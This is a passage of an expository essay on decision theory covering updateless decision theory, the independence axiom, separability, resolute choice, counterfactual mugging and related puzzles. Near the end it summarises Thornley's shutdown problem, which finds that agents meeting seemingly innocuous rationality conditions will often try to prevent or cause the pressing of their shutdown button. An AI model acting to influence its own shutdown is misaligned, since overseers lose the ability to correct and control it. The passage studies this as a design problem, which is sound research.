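This has the structure of Newcomb's problem. The extra 2.5 today corresponds to the $1,000 in the transparent box, and the later rewards correspond to the million. In *Models of preference reversals and personal rules*, Arló-Costa (2005) examined whether Ainslie's theory could solve Newcomb's problem itself. In Newcomb's problem, though, the million is already in the box or absent from it, whereas here the agent has yet to make the later choices. If the agent will remember waiting today and be encouraged by it, waiting also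 has a causal effect on those choices, so an agent who follows causal decision theory may have reason to wait too. Pettigrew notes that someone who already accepts evidential decision theory can use the argument to show that we should resist temptation, while someone who is sure that we should resist can use it to support evidential decision theory.

The argument's treatment of temptation resembles one part of UDT. An agent that regards its decision as the output of an algorithm that will run again on every later occasion will treat today's choice as settling all the later ones. But the agent does not have to be updateless, since it knows that it is day 10 and discounts from day 10. It is not resolute either, because once it takes the evidence into account, it most wants to wait.

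Its reason to wait also disappears when there are too few later occasions. In the original example the choice comes up only once, so even the evidential agent takes the 10. Suppose instead that the agent knows there will be exactly thirty-one occasions. On each of the last seven, it gives in because fewer than seven later choices remain, too few to outweigh the 2.5. If it foresees this, waiting earlier is no evidence that it will wait on those seven, and the case for waiting unravels back to the first occasion, as Gauthier's test did over a known number of coin tosses. Coffee breaks are less vulnerable to this, since few people know which one will be their last. A resolute agent that plans on day 0 to wait every time will wait on all thirty-one occasions.

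## Giving up separability and the independence axiom

A plan can require a different choice from the one an agent would later make, even if the agent's preferences never change. The resolute agent in the Allais tree gambles, although it would take the million if it faced the same choice as a new problem. The UDT agent pays Omega $100, although it would refuse in a new problem with no other branch. Both agents therefore violate separability. The Allais agent does so to keep preferences that violate the independence axiom. UDT usually ranks policies by expected utility, which satisfies the axiom, but Dai and others have linked the theory to doubts about the axiom.

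### From three principles to the axiom

If an agent prefers gamble A to gamble B, the independence axiom requires it to also prefer a chance *p* of A, with gamble C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 forum essay, explains what the independence axiom adds to the theory of expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from four axioms. Three of them ensure that an agent can rank all gambles consistently and that its ranking does not jump when a probability changes slightly. Independence makes the value of a gamble the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes, so anyone who accepts all four axioms must accept expected utility.

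Hammond's argument derives independence from plan reduction, dynamic consistency and separability. Suppose an agent prefers A to B when those are its only options. In a larger decision tree, the agent reaches this choice with probability *p* and otherwise receives C.

1. By separability, the agent will take A if it reaches the choice, because it would take A in a new problem.
2. By dynamic consistency, the only plan it can have accepted at the start is to take A. If it had accepted the plan to take B, then B would also have to be acceptable on arrival.
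3. By plan reduction, the agent judges each plan by the gamble it yields. It accepted the plan to take A and rejected the plan to take B, so

$$pA + (1-p)C \;\succ\; pB + (1-p)C$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to". The steps work for any C and for any *p* above zero, so the agent satisfies the axiom.

Economists who wanted to keep other preferences had to reject a premise, and they did not all reject the same one. According to Wakker (1997), in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Karni and Safra gave up dynamic consistency and adopted sophisticated choice. (In McClennen's finer division of the principles, the sophisticated agent gives up normal-form/extensive-form coincidence instead.) Grant, Kajii and Polak gave up reduction, which lets an agent care about how a gamble unfolds as well as its final probabilities. Wakker reports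 that the most common response was to reject separability and keep the other two principles, as Machina and McClennen did.

A similar result holds when the agent does not know the probabilities. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi explains it with the statistician Leonard Savage's rule for finding out what an agent would prefer after learning that some event had occurred. We take two bets, give both the same payoff if the event does not occur, and ask which one the agent prefers beforehand. The rule gives a definite answer only if the choice of that payoff does not affect the agent's preference, a requirement Savage called the sure-thing principle. Siniscalchi notes that separability and dynamic consistency together are equivalent to Savage's rule and the sure-thing principle.

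Many people violate the principle when they bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with 30 black balls and 60 others that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. If yellow pays nothing, they would rather win $10 on black than on red, because they know how many black balls there are. If yellow also pays $10, they would rather win on red, because they know that 60 balls are red or yellow. If they then learn that the ball is not yellow, Savage's rule does not determine whether they prefer to bet on black or red, because the answer depends on what yellow would have paid. The usual method of updating assumes that payoffs in ruled-out cases do not matter.

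### Machina's mother

Machina's best-known example against separability, which Wakker retells, involves a mother with a single treat for her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing one of them because she thinks it is fairer. This violates independence, which requires her to be indifferent between choosing and tossing a coin if she is indifferent between the two children.

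She announces that Abigail will get the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails, and the coin lands heads. Benjamin asks her to toss again. If she considered only what could still happen, she would agree, since she prefers a toss to handing the treat to Abigail. But she would then agree after every later toss too, and nobody would ever get the treat. Instead, she gives it to Abigail, because Benjamin has already had his chance. Her preference for the toss was about both branches together, so she has no reason to judge the heads branch as if the tails branch had never existed.

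A defender of independence can reply that we have described the outcomes too crudely. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" may be a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her", and the mother can prefer the first without violating the axiom. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* defends the Allais preferences in the same way. Someone who gets nothing after turning down a guaranteed million may be more disappointed than someone who was always likely to get nothing. The essay argues that we could explain away any pattern of choices like this, so the axiom would rule nothing out. It targets the version of the axiom in which outcomes are tangible things, such as sums of money or lives saved.

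### Choices in the branch that did not happen

In the Allais tree, the agent has no choice to make in the branch that pays nothing. When the other branch also contains a choice, a resolute agent has to consider what it would have done there. Wakker gives an example with a fair coin.

- After heads, the agent chooses between an even chance of $112, an even chance of $100, and a certain $40.
- After tails, it chooses between an even chance of $100 and a certain $40.

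The agent gives extra weight to certainty. Its best plan is to take the $112 gamble after heads and the $100 gamble after tails, which Wakker values at 26.0. The plan to take $40 in both cases is worth almost as much, 25.7, because it removes all risk.

Suppose the coin has landed heads, and consider how the agent ranks the other two options there, the $100 gamble and the $40. Most economists held fixed the agent's plan to gamble after tails. Combined with that plan, the $100 gamble is worth 24.2 and the $40 is worth 23.9, so the agent prefers the gamble. Wakker thinks this is a mistake. He evaluates each act together with the best choice the agent could have planned for the other branch. If the $112 gamble had not been available, the agent would have planned to take $40 after both results, so he says it should prefer the $40.

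Dai's 2010 correction to UDT was similar, because it made the agent choose its outputs for all inputs together.

Both theories also need a way to choose between equally good plans. If the mother in Machina's example had announced nothing, giving the treat to Abigail on heads and Benjamin on tails would be as good as the reverse, so after heads Wakker's method would rank the two children equally. But if she then picked Benjamin, and would also have picked him after tails, she would have given him the treat without a fair toss. She avoids this by choosing one plan beforehand, much as Dai's two numbered copies coordinate by both breaking ties the same way.

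Giving up separability also makes decisions harder to calculate, because the best act now may depend on everything that could have happened earlier but did not. Machina suggested that an agent can ignore old branches once they have little bearing on its future. Border and Segal argued that if an agent's preferences are smooth enough and its plans for other branches are fixed, its choices approach expected utility as the initial probability of its present branch shrinks. Everyone eventually reaches branches that once seemed very unlikely, so an agent's choices might move closer to expected utility with age and become easier to calculate. Wakker constructed a case where this does not happen because the other branch contains a choice.

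### Dai's doubts about independence

Dai published *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* about two months before he proposed UDT in 2009. He thought the axiom made sense for uncertainty about which possible world is actual. Only one of those worlds exists, so what would have happened in another should not affect what you want in this one. But if you are uncertain about where you are within a world, both places exist, and what happens in one can affect the other "either physically, or in one's preferences".

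He illustrates the second possibility with a game. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works.

Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works, you have no idea which, and you and your copy will press the same button. Pressing A or B then has a 50% chance of success, while pressing C is certain to succeed. To you, however, C looks like a 50% chance of getting vaccine A and a 50% chance of getting vaccine B. The two vaccines are equally good prospects, so by independence C should be no better than either. This reasoning fails because the value of receiving vaccine A depends on what your copy receives.

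You could instead describe each button by what it does for both of you, for example "both of us receive vaccine A". This removes the conflict with independence, but it also leaves no use for the probability that you are the original. Dai concluded that decision theory would have to be extended before it was clear what arguments over such probabilities were about.

In the comments, Nesov extended the point to uncertainty of every kind, arguing that possible worlds can trade with each other. In one example from the discussion, a fair coin determines which of two agents will exist. Each can produce either a small benefit that it values itself or a larger benefit that only the other agent would value. Suppose the benefits are 1 and 3. Before the toss, each agent's expected benefit is 0.5 if each would help itself and 1.5 if each would produce what the other wanted. This counts as a trade only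 if each agent can work out what the other would do.

One participant did not believe in such trades. He said that if your possible futures seem to interact, you have represented them incorrectly, and that you should keep your $100 in counterfactual mugging. The first claim does not imply the second. A correct representation of the mugging would include the prize's dependence on the agent's policy, and paying would then be the better policy by the probabilities from before the toss.

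Dai later recalled, in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, that UDT came partly from asking what happens if we drop the axiom. His 2009 proposal still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, but he called this a placeholder. He believes the question of what should replace it is still open.

### Dependence in values and dependence in the world

Counterfactual mugging can appear to violate independence. On its own, keeping the money is better than paying $100. But an even chance of paying $100 or getting "the prize Omega gives" is worth $4,950, while an even chance of keeping the money or getting "the prize Omega gives" is worth nothing. Mixing both options with the same prize seems to reverse the preference.

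In fact, the added part is not the same in both cases. "The prize Omega gives" is $10,000 for an agent that would pay and $0 for an agent that would refuse. If we write out the amounts, the agent is comparing

$$\tfrac12(-100) + \tfrac12(10{,}000) \quad\text{with}\quad \tfrac12(0) + \tfrac12(0)$$

and the axiom requires the second term to be the same on both sides.

We can check this by fixing what happens after heads. If Omega gives $10,000 after heads whatever the agent would have done, paying after tails is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $5,000. If Omega gives nothing after heads whatever the agent would have done, paying is worth −$50 and refusing is worth $0. A UDT agent refuses in both cases, as independence requires. An agent with the Allais preferences violates independence, because it plans to gamble if the 0.89 branch pays nothing and to take the million if that branch pays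 $1 million, even though its choice doesn't affect what the branch pays.

The branches therefore depend on each other in different ways. The Allais agent's values create the dependence, because it likes an option more or less depending on what it would have received otherwise, whereas with a predictor the dependence is in the world, because the agent's policy affects what it would have received otherwise. Dai's 2009 post already mentioned both kinds of dependence.

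In the last step of the derivation of independence, the plan to take A and the plan to take B come with the same C. A predictor can make C different for the two plans, so an agent can violate separability without violating independence.

The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, a case raised in the 2026 discussion, makes this clearer. Suppose Omega tosses a coin, asks the agent for $1 however it lands, and fines the agent $100 if it would have refused after the other result. Whichever way the coin lands, an agent that always pays loses $1 and one that always refuses loses $100. Once the coin has landed, however, refusing saves $1 and cannot affect what the agent would have done after the other result. An agent that considers only what can still happen therefore refuses after either result and loses $100. An agent can prefer losing $1 to losing $100 without taking a position on independence,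 because neither policy involves risk. The essay's author also thought that the case had more to do with Newcomb's problem than with violations of the axiom.

The essay claims that UDT violates independence. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a UDT agent "still obeys independence when choosing a policy". On this view, the agent has an ordinary utility function but applies it to whole policies. The commenter is right about UDT as Dai defined it in 2009 and 2010, provided the agent knows how each world would unfold, because it then ranks policies by a sum weighted with fixed probabilities.

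### Garrabrant's argument against expected utility

Scott Garrabrant, who writes about the theory of rational agents, drew a more radical conclusion. In a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length, he called expected utility maximization a mistake. As far as he knows, every argument for it assumes or implies that an agent that learns how something turned out stops caring about the worlds where it turned out differently. Updateless agents still care about those worlds. He thinks the discovery of updatelessness should have led people to abandon utility theory, and that they failed to notice.

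His objection works against Hammond's argument, which uses separability, and also affects an argument that Benja Fallenstein made on LessWrong in 2012. She imagined a perfectly rational genie choosing a complete plan on your behalf. Under her version of the independence axiom, if one of an experiment's two possible results would make a course of action more attractive than it seems now, and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive. This is plausible if the judgment you would make after a result should guide you now. An updateless agent can deny that it should, because it does not rank policies by how they would look after each observation.

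Rejecting these arguments leaves an updateless agent free to violate independence, but it does not give the agent a reason to do so. Suppose an updateless agent ranks policies with Buchak's theory and shares Rhoda's attitude to risk, under which an even chance of a better outcome receives a weight of only one quarter. If we treat dollars as utilities and call Omega's prize *X*, the policy of paying is worth

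$$-100 + \tfrac14(X + 100)$$

and refusing is worth zero. This agent pays if the prize is more than $300, while a UDT agent pays if it is more than $100. Both consider the heads branch after seeing tails, and they disagree only about how much risk is worth taking. Updatelessness does not tell us which of them is right.

The essay tries to give a positive reason by defending the Allais preferences. It argues that an agent with a large safety net in one branch can bear more risk in another. A commenter pointed out that this gets the pattern backwards. People take the certain million when the other branch also pays $1 million, and they gamble when the other branch pays nothing. The essay also argues that a certain million is valuable because it guarantees a floor. That fits the pattern better, but it may not persuade someone who does not already value certainty for its own sake.

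The essay's other main example is a gambler who bets to maximize the long-run growth of her wealth. Her best way to bet depends on whether her gains compound, which the author takes as evidence that her preferences violate independence. A commenter replied that she may have a single utility function, the logarithm of her wealth, and need different strategies in different environments. The author disagrees because, on his account, she should not be risk-averse at all when her gains only add up. If the commenter is right, this dependence comes from her environment and not from her values, as it does for a UDT agent facing a predictor.

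### Does this honor sunk costs?

Economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein object that agents who give up separability may honor sunk costs, letting money they can no longer recover affect what they do next. Siniscalchi discusses their example, which uses the urn with 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow. The agent judges each plan by its worst expected payoff over all possible mixes of red and yellow. It can first pay $3 to make yellow pay $10 instead of nothing. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, it bets $10 on black or red.

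The best plan is to pay the $3 and then bet on red. This wins on red or yellow, so it has a known two-thirds chance of winning and is worth about $3.67 after the fee. The best plan without paying is to bet on black, which is worth about $3.33. If the fee were $4, the first plan would be worth about $2.67, so the agent would keep its money and bet on black. When the ball is not yellow, the agent therefore bets on red if it has paid the fee and on black if it hasn't, even though it has the same information and the same two bets to choose from in both cases.

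Siniscalchi replies that the fee only determines which plan is best at the start. If the fee is zero, an agent who would have received $10 on yellow still bets on red, and one who would have received nothing still bets on black. Their choices depend on how much yellow would have paid. By contrast, someone who sits through a dull film because he bought a ticket might have left if the ticket had been free.

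This answers the charge about sunk costs, but the agent's choice still depends on a payoff that it knows it will not receive. Siniscalchi says that this dependence is the point of giving up separability, and that objecting to it only expresses a preference for a different theory. He considers preferences rational if they are transitive, never lead to an option that is certain to be worse, and the agent endorses them on reflection. That standard is permissive, since the man at the dull film might also stand by his choice after thinking it over.

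Siniscalchi uses another urn to explain a different worry about giving up separability. The urn has 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 31 are red, and the rest are yellow. The agent again learns that the ball is not yellow and bets on black or red.

- If yellow would have paid the same as a winning bet, the best plan is to bet on red. Under a rule that Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed for keeping to such plans, the agent goes on as if there were 30 or 31 red balls.
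- If yellow would have paid nothing, the best plan is to bet on black, and under the same rule the agent allows for any number of red balls from 0 to 30.

The agent has learned the same thing about the urn in both cases, but it ends up with very different views about how many red balls there might be. Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback of preserving dynamic consistency, since uncertainty of this kind is supposed to reflect the agent's information. He limits the objection to cases like this one, where the agent has no single set of probabilities, so it does not apply to the Allais agent, which knows all the probabilities.

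It does not apply to UDT either, because a UDT agent ranks policies by a single prior that it never adjusts to fit the plan. The agent also does not honor sunk costs. If Omega charged everyone $50 before the toss, both policies would be worth $50 less, and the agent would still pay.

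## Arguments from exploitation, free information and self-endorsement

Agents that keep separability can waste money too. A sophisticated agent that foresees departing from its best plan will pay to prevent this, and will sometimes pay to avoid learning something. Defenders of resolute choice and of UDT can both cite these costs as reasons to follow plans, but the costs support one theory better than the other.

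### The price of a binding device

Suppose Parfit's hitchhiker is a sophisticated agent who can buy a device that will force him to pay once he reaches the city, and the driver can see whether he has it. His prospects are worth 10,000 without the device and 989,010 with it, so he should be willing to give as much as 979,010 for it. A resolute agent gets the same prospects without buying the device, because it plans in the desert to pay and then pays. A UDT agent doesn't need the device either.

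The argument against the sophisticated agent has four premises:

1. The agent would later depart from the plan it now judges best.
2. It foresees this, so it will pay to prevent it.
3. It could have carried out the plan without paying anyone.
4. A way of choosing is defective if it makes an agent pay for something it could have had for nothing.

A naive hitchhiker does not satisfy the second premise. He believes he will pay in the city, so nobody can sell him the device, and the driver usually leaves him behind.

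The sophisticated agent can dispute the third premise. It was never going to pay the driver without the device, so buying the device was the best thing it could do. On this defense, the agent suffers because it cannot bind itself, not because its decision rule is at fault. Meacham considered and rejected this defense. Sylvester Kollin, who comments on LessWrong as SMK, explains that Meacham used cohesive decision theory mainly to answer the claim that agents who can't bind themselves will meet disaster under every decision rule. A cohesive agent pays the driver without a device, so the disaster is not inevitable.

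The exploitation argument applies only to plans the agent could have made beforehand. In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the agent hears of the offer after the coin has landed tails, so nobody could have sold it a device for that case in advance. At most, someone could have sold it a general device that would make it do whatever it would have planned. If the agent thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of meeting Omega, the part of the device that covers this case would have been worth about half a cent. The argument therefore supports UDT mainly in cases where a resolute agent with a plan would act as UDT recommends.

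Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, raises a more general objection to exploitation arguments. He imagines an agent that faces two choices in a row. The first is between 1 unit of utility for certain and a gamble that gives 3 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The second is the same, except that the gamble gives 3 if it does not rain. An agent that always chooses the option with the best worst case takes the certain unit twice and ends up with 2, although the two gambles together would have given it 3 whatever the weather. Buchak's Rhoda does the same if she thinks rain is 50% likely, because she values each gamble at only 0.75.

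Pettigrew doubts that this is enough to condemn a decision rule. A rule that works badly in one situation may make up for it in others, which the argument does not consider. In a coauthored forum post, Jesse Clifton likewise stresses that such arguments show what an agent is disposed to do. Whether the agent loses anything depends on the offers it receives.

Rhoda's result also depends on foresight. If she is resolute and knows that both offers are coming, she plans to take both gambles and gets 3. Suppose instead that she gives the second offer probability *q*. The plan to take every gamble is then worth 3((1 + *q*)/2)² to her, and the plan to decline them all is worth 1 + *q*². She should plan to gamble only if *q* is above about 0.17. If she thought the second offer less likely than that and it arrives anyway, she will have declined the first gamble and will end up with 2. Ranking policies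 from a prior standpoint does not help, because her prior also gave the second offer a low probability.

### When free information does harm

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the prospects of an agent that maximizes expected utility. As Pettigrew states the theorem, the agent must know which decision it will face, know that it will update on what it learns, and know that it will then choose the act with the highest expected utility. In the notation of the doctor's case, the result is

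$$\max_{a}\sum_{o}P(o)\,EU(a\mid o)\;\le\;\sum_{o}P(o)\,\max_{a}EU(a\mid o)$$

The left-hand side is the value of choosing one act before observing anything, and the right-hand side is the value of choosing the best act after each observation. The agent could still choose the same act after every observation, so the right-hand side cannot be smaller. For the doctor, the left-hand side is 75 and the right-hand side is 80, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 5.

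Like the theorem about best plans, the inequality can fail if the agent does not value gambles branch by branch, as with Allais preferences, or if a predictor makes one branch depend on what the agent would do in another.

When Rhoda has an 89% chance of $1 million outright, and otherwise chooses between $1 million and the gamble on $5 million, she plans to take the million but would gamble if she reached the choice. At the start, she values the plan to take the million at 1 and the plan to gamble at 0.9901. A sophisticated Rhoda would therefore give up as much as 0.0099, about 1% of the value she places on a million, to make the choice before finding out whether she will face it. A resolute Rhoda can find out first and still take the million.

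Even an agent that maximizes expected utility may pay to stay ignorant when a predictor is involved. Suppose Omega explains counterfactual mugging before it tosses the coin or makes its prediction, and lets the agent either settle its answer now or wait to see the coin. If the agent settles now, it agrees to pay after tails, which has an expected value of $4,950. If it waits and updates, it will refuse to pay after tails, so Omega gives it nothing after heads. The agent would therefore pay up to $4,950 to settle its answer before seeing the coin.

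If Omega has already made its prediction, a causal agent sees no benefit in settling early, since its answer can't change the reward, but an evidential agent would still pay. The two also differ in Newcomb's problem if they can look inside the opaque box before choosing. An evidential agent would pay up to $979,000 not to look, because looking would lead it to take both boxes, cutting its expectation from $990,000 to $11,000. A causal agent takes both boxes either way, so it would pay nothing.

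A resolute agent with advance warning and a UDT agent both avoid these costs. An agent that learns something can still follow any plan available to an agent that learns nothing, because a plan can prescribe the same act whatever the agent observes. So an agent that ranks whole plans and carries out the best one cannot lower its prospects by looking, unless somebody responds to the fact that it looked. These prospects are assessed from the planning standpoint, so the agent may still lose $100 after looking.

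A resolute agent pays only if it learned the rules before the result of the toss, so learning them in time is worth $4,950 to it on average. The same information is worth nothing to a UDT agent. But the resolute agent could not have calculated this value in advance, because it would have needed to know the rules, and once it knew them it could simply have made a plan.

Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, identifies which part of dynamic consistency protects an agent from harmful information. For two bets that pay the same unless some event occurs, dynamic consistency has two directions. The first requires that if the agent prefers one bet at the start, it still prefers that bet after learning that the event has occurred. The second requires that if the agent would prefer one bet after learning this, it already prefers that bet at the start.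 Galanis proves, for a broad class of preferences over bets, that the second direction is equivalent to always preferring more information to less.

Galanis illustrates the failure with an urn that contains 40 black balls and 80 others, red or yellow in an unknown mix. One bet pays $1 if the drawn ball is red or yellow, and the other pays $1 if it is black or yellow. An agent that judges each bet by the worst possible mix for that bet values the first at 67 cents and the second at 33 cents. If it learns that the ball is not yellow, however, it prefers the second bet, since there may be no red balls. If it learns that the ball is yellow, the bets are equally good, and he supposes that it again takes the second. Either way, the informed agent takes the bet it initially valued at 33 cents, so it would pay up to 33 cents beforehand not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

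Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who raised the sunk-cost objection, also object that such preferences lead people to avoid information. Galanis replies that some of these preferences meet a weaker standard. An agent with these preferences may decline to replace its uninformed choice entirely with its informed one, but it still prefers some mixture of the two to the uninformed choice alone. The worst-case agent fails even this standard, because every cent of the stake that it moves to the other bet lowers the value of the whole.

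One can also deny that avoiding information is irrational. A sophisticated agent that expects to use information badly, by its present standards, has good reason to refuse it, just as the hitchhiker has good reason to buy the device. If so, the argument from free information depends on the same disputed premise as the argument from exploitation, that an agent is at fault if it cannot carry out a plan without help.

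### Would an agent choose its own way of choosing?

One can also ask whether an agent would choose its own way of making decisions, rather than look for situations in which it loses money. Kollin traces this idea to a 1982 paper by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, and also cites Meacham and Pettigrew. Pettigrew calls a decision theory self-recommending if an agent using it to choose among decision theories would find it permissible, and self-undermining otherwise.

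Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. A self-undermining theory implies that the agent may not rationally use it, and if the theory correctly identified exactly which options are rationally permissible, that implication would be true. But Pettigrew thinks it could never be irrational to use a correct theory, at least for an agent who has no trouble calculating what it implies. A theory that isn't self-undermining may still be incorrect, since a theory that permits every option also permits its own use.

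To run the test, Pettigrew supposes that an agent will face a decision with two options and two possible states of the world, but does not yet know the payoffs. Expected utility theory passes because it selects the option with the highest expected utility in each possible decision, so no other theory can have a higher average. Pettigrew proves this only for Savage's version, in which the state of the world does not depend on the agent's choice. He leaves causal and evidential decision theory for future work, so his result does not cover the decision problems involving predictors that motivated UDT.

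Agents with many attitudes to risk would not choose to follow Buchak's theory if they judged it by its own standard. When all payoffs are equally likely and the first state has a probability of 0.3, an agent with Rhoda's attitude would rather hand its decisions to a somewhat less cautious agent, though not to one that maximizes expected utility. In the choice about $1 million, for example, Rhoda would rather commit beforehand to taking the million than decide by her own rule when she faces the choice. She rejects her own way of choosing because she compares whole strategies when she chooses among theories, but then has to apply the theory to one decision at a time. If she compared whole strategies and carried out the best one, she would have no reason to want a different way of choosing.

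In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) reach a similar verdict on theories that accommodate risk, for some kinds of uncertainty about which decisions the agent will face. They find, however, that popular rules for agents with a range of probabilities never straightforwardly undermine themselves, but often require the agent to coordinate its choices across different decisions by adopting a strategy that follows expected utility theory.

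Kollin has considered extending the test to theories of choice over time. He thinks that sophisticated choice "might be self-undermining", but that this may depend on how one interprets sophistication and resoluteness. The hitchhiker, for example, would become resolute if he could do so simply by deciding to, for the same reason that he would buy the device. Pettigrew's test allows this, because Pettigrew assumes that an agent that adopts a theory will choose as the theory requires. But if the hitchhiker expects to go back to his old way of choosing once he reaches the city, he cannot become resolute, and sophisticated choice might then be the best way of choosing open to him.

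A related argument is that a good theory should be "dynamically stable". Another participant in Kollin's discussion defined this as meaning that an agent following the theory always acts as a resolute version of itself would. Kollin replied that this begs the question. Sophisticated choice is dynamically consistent in the ordinary sense, since the agent adopts only plans that it will carry out. It fails the stricter test because that test uses resolute behavior as the standard.

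Two rival theories may also both pass the test. In Dai's population of mostly UDT agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, the causal agents average 2.8 and the UDT agents 1.8, so a causal agent that could change its theory would keep it. A UDT agent would also keep its theory. It regards its decision as one that all the UDT agents make together, so if it switched, they would all switch, everyone would defect, and its average would fall to 1.

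Parfit's view that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally conflicts with Pettigrew's premise that a correct theory cannot undermine itself. That premise is most plausible when a theory affects the agent only through the options it selects, as in Pettigrew's test. In the hitchhiker case, however, the driver responds to what the hitchhiker would do in the city, so the hitchhiker's theory can lead to his death before he makes that choice.

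### Wanting to be an agent that pays

Even if everyone would want to be an agent that pays Omega, it would not follow that paying is rational for someone who has just seen tails. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as Gauthier's claim that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating selects it. Parfit rejects Gauthier's claim.

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) distinguishes three branches of decision theory. Descriptive decision theory is about how actual agents behave, normative decision theory is about how rational agents behave, and what he calls constructive decision theory is about how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can create agents that behave that way. His example is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

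Thornley proves that agents satisfying certain innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. One of these conditions is backward induction, which requires the agent to predict what it would choose at the next step, much as a sophisticated agent does. A designer might therefore want an agent to violate a condition that looks like part of rationality. For each condition, Thornley suggests asking whether one could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. On a first look, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

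Kollin applies the distinction to updatelessness, and expects different answers to whether updatelessness is normatively compelling, whether we should build updateless AIs, and whether some agents will commit to being updateless. Dai also treats the first two questions differently, since he is surer about building AIs that pay Omega than about paying Omega himself.

These attitudes are compatible because a programmer usually decides what to build before any coin has landed. If Omega has not yet made its prediction, he can expect a machine that meets Omega to earn him $4,950 more if it is built to pay than if it is built to refuse. He can reach this conclusion by ordinary updating and causal reasoning, even if he would refuse to pay Omega himself. But if he writes the program after seeing the coin land tails, a machine that pays can only lose him $100, so he will build one that refuses unless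 he already has some reason of his own to be updateless.

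## Objections to letting the earlier plan govern

A programmer can have good reason to build a machine that pays Omega. But many philosophers think no such reason could make it rational for the machine to hand over $100 after the coin lands tails, when it knows it will get nothing in return. They make the same objection to a resolute agent that keeps to a plan it would now rather abandon.

### Refusing what one prefers

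The philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes this objection using an agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent owns A, and a trader makes it up to three offers.

1. It can pay a small fee to keep A and end the dealing.
2. If it declines, it can swap A for B and end the dealing.
3. If it declines again, it can swap A for C.

The agent would accept the third offer, since it prefers C to A. Foreseeing this, it would accept the second, since it prefers B to C. So at the start it must choose between ending up with B and paying a fee to keep A, and it pays the fee. A resolute agent declines all three offers and keeps A without paying.

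Gustafsson's dilemma concerns what this agent wants when it hears the third offer. If it still prefers C, it turns down the option it likes more, all things considered, and he thinks that is irrational. Gauthier would answer that the plan has left the agent better off than it would have been without one. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason to adopt the plan, but by the third offer the alternative to following it is C, which the agent prefers.

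If adopting the plan has changed what the agent wants, it no longer acts against its preferences. But an agent that can escape exploitation only by giving up its circular preferences seems to have conceded that something was wrong with them. Gustafsson adds that adopting a plan that alters one's later preferences is a further act, which the decision tree should show as a separate option. The trader could then charge for that option, and if the price were high enough, the agent would again be open to exploitation.

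The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans for their own sake, and so prefer "A after keeping my plan" to "C after breaking it". Following the philosopher John Broome, Gustafsson denies that it is rational to care about this. Any reasons the agent had for the plan no longer apply, and the fact that it once decided on the plan is not itself a reason to follow it.

A more modest agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This matters for agents that cannot compare all their options. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has no preference between either of them and B. It trades A for B, and then someone offers it A− for B. If it accepts, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. It could avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it had turned down earlier. In an online exchange about such a policy, Gustafsson objected that the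 agent has no reason to rule out A− at the second choice, because A is no longer available and no remaining option is better than A−. He also pointed out that the agent could avoid the loss by forming a preference between A and B, so avoiding exploitation does not require the policy. He saw no reason to treat artificial agents differently.

A UDT agent does not fit either side of the dilemma. When it pays Omega, it follows its ranking of policies, which has not changed since before the toss. Paying goes against a ranking of the outcomes still possible, but the agent never uses such a ranking to choose. Gustafsson's argument assumes that an agent's preferences at a choice point concern only the prospects it can still reach. Someone who rejects separability will also reject that assumption, but must then explain why a ranking based on outdated probabilities should count as what the agent wants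 now.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which letting the earlier plan govern is hard to accept. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to see which box you would take, and put a bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted you would take the right-hand box. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict your choices again.

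Causal and evidential decision theorists pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under functional decision theory you should take the box with the bomb, because if your algorithm returned "left", it would also have returned "left" in the simulation, and there would have been no bomb. Taking that box violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the option with the best outcome.

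Suppose the simulated agent reads the same note as the real one, and death by fire is as bad for you as losing *D* dollars. Before the prediction, the expected loss is *D*/10²⁴ dollars for a policy of taking the left-hand box and about $100 for a policy of taking the right-hand box. The left-hand policy is better unless *D* is more than 10²⁶. If the predictor erred once in a thousand cases, the left-hand policy would be better only if *D* were below 100,000, so a UDT agent that valued its life at more than $100,000 would pay $100 to take the right-hand box.

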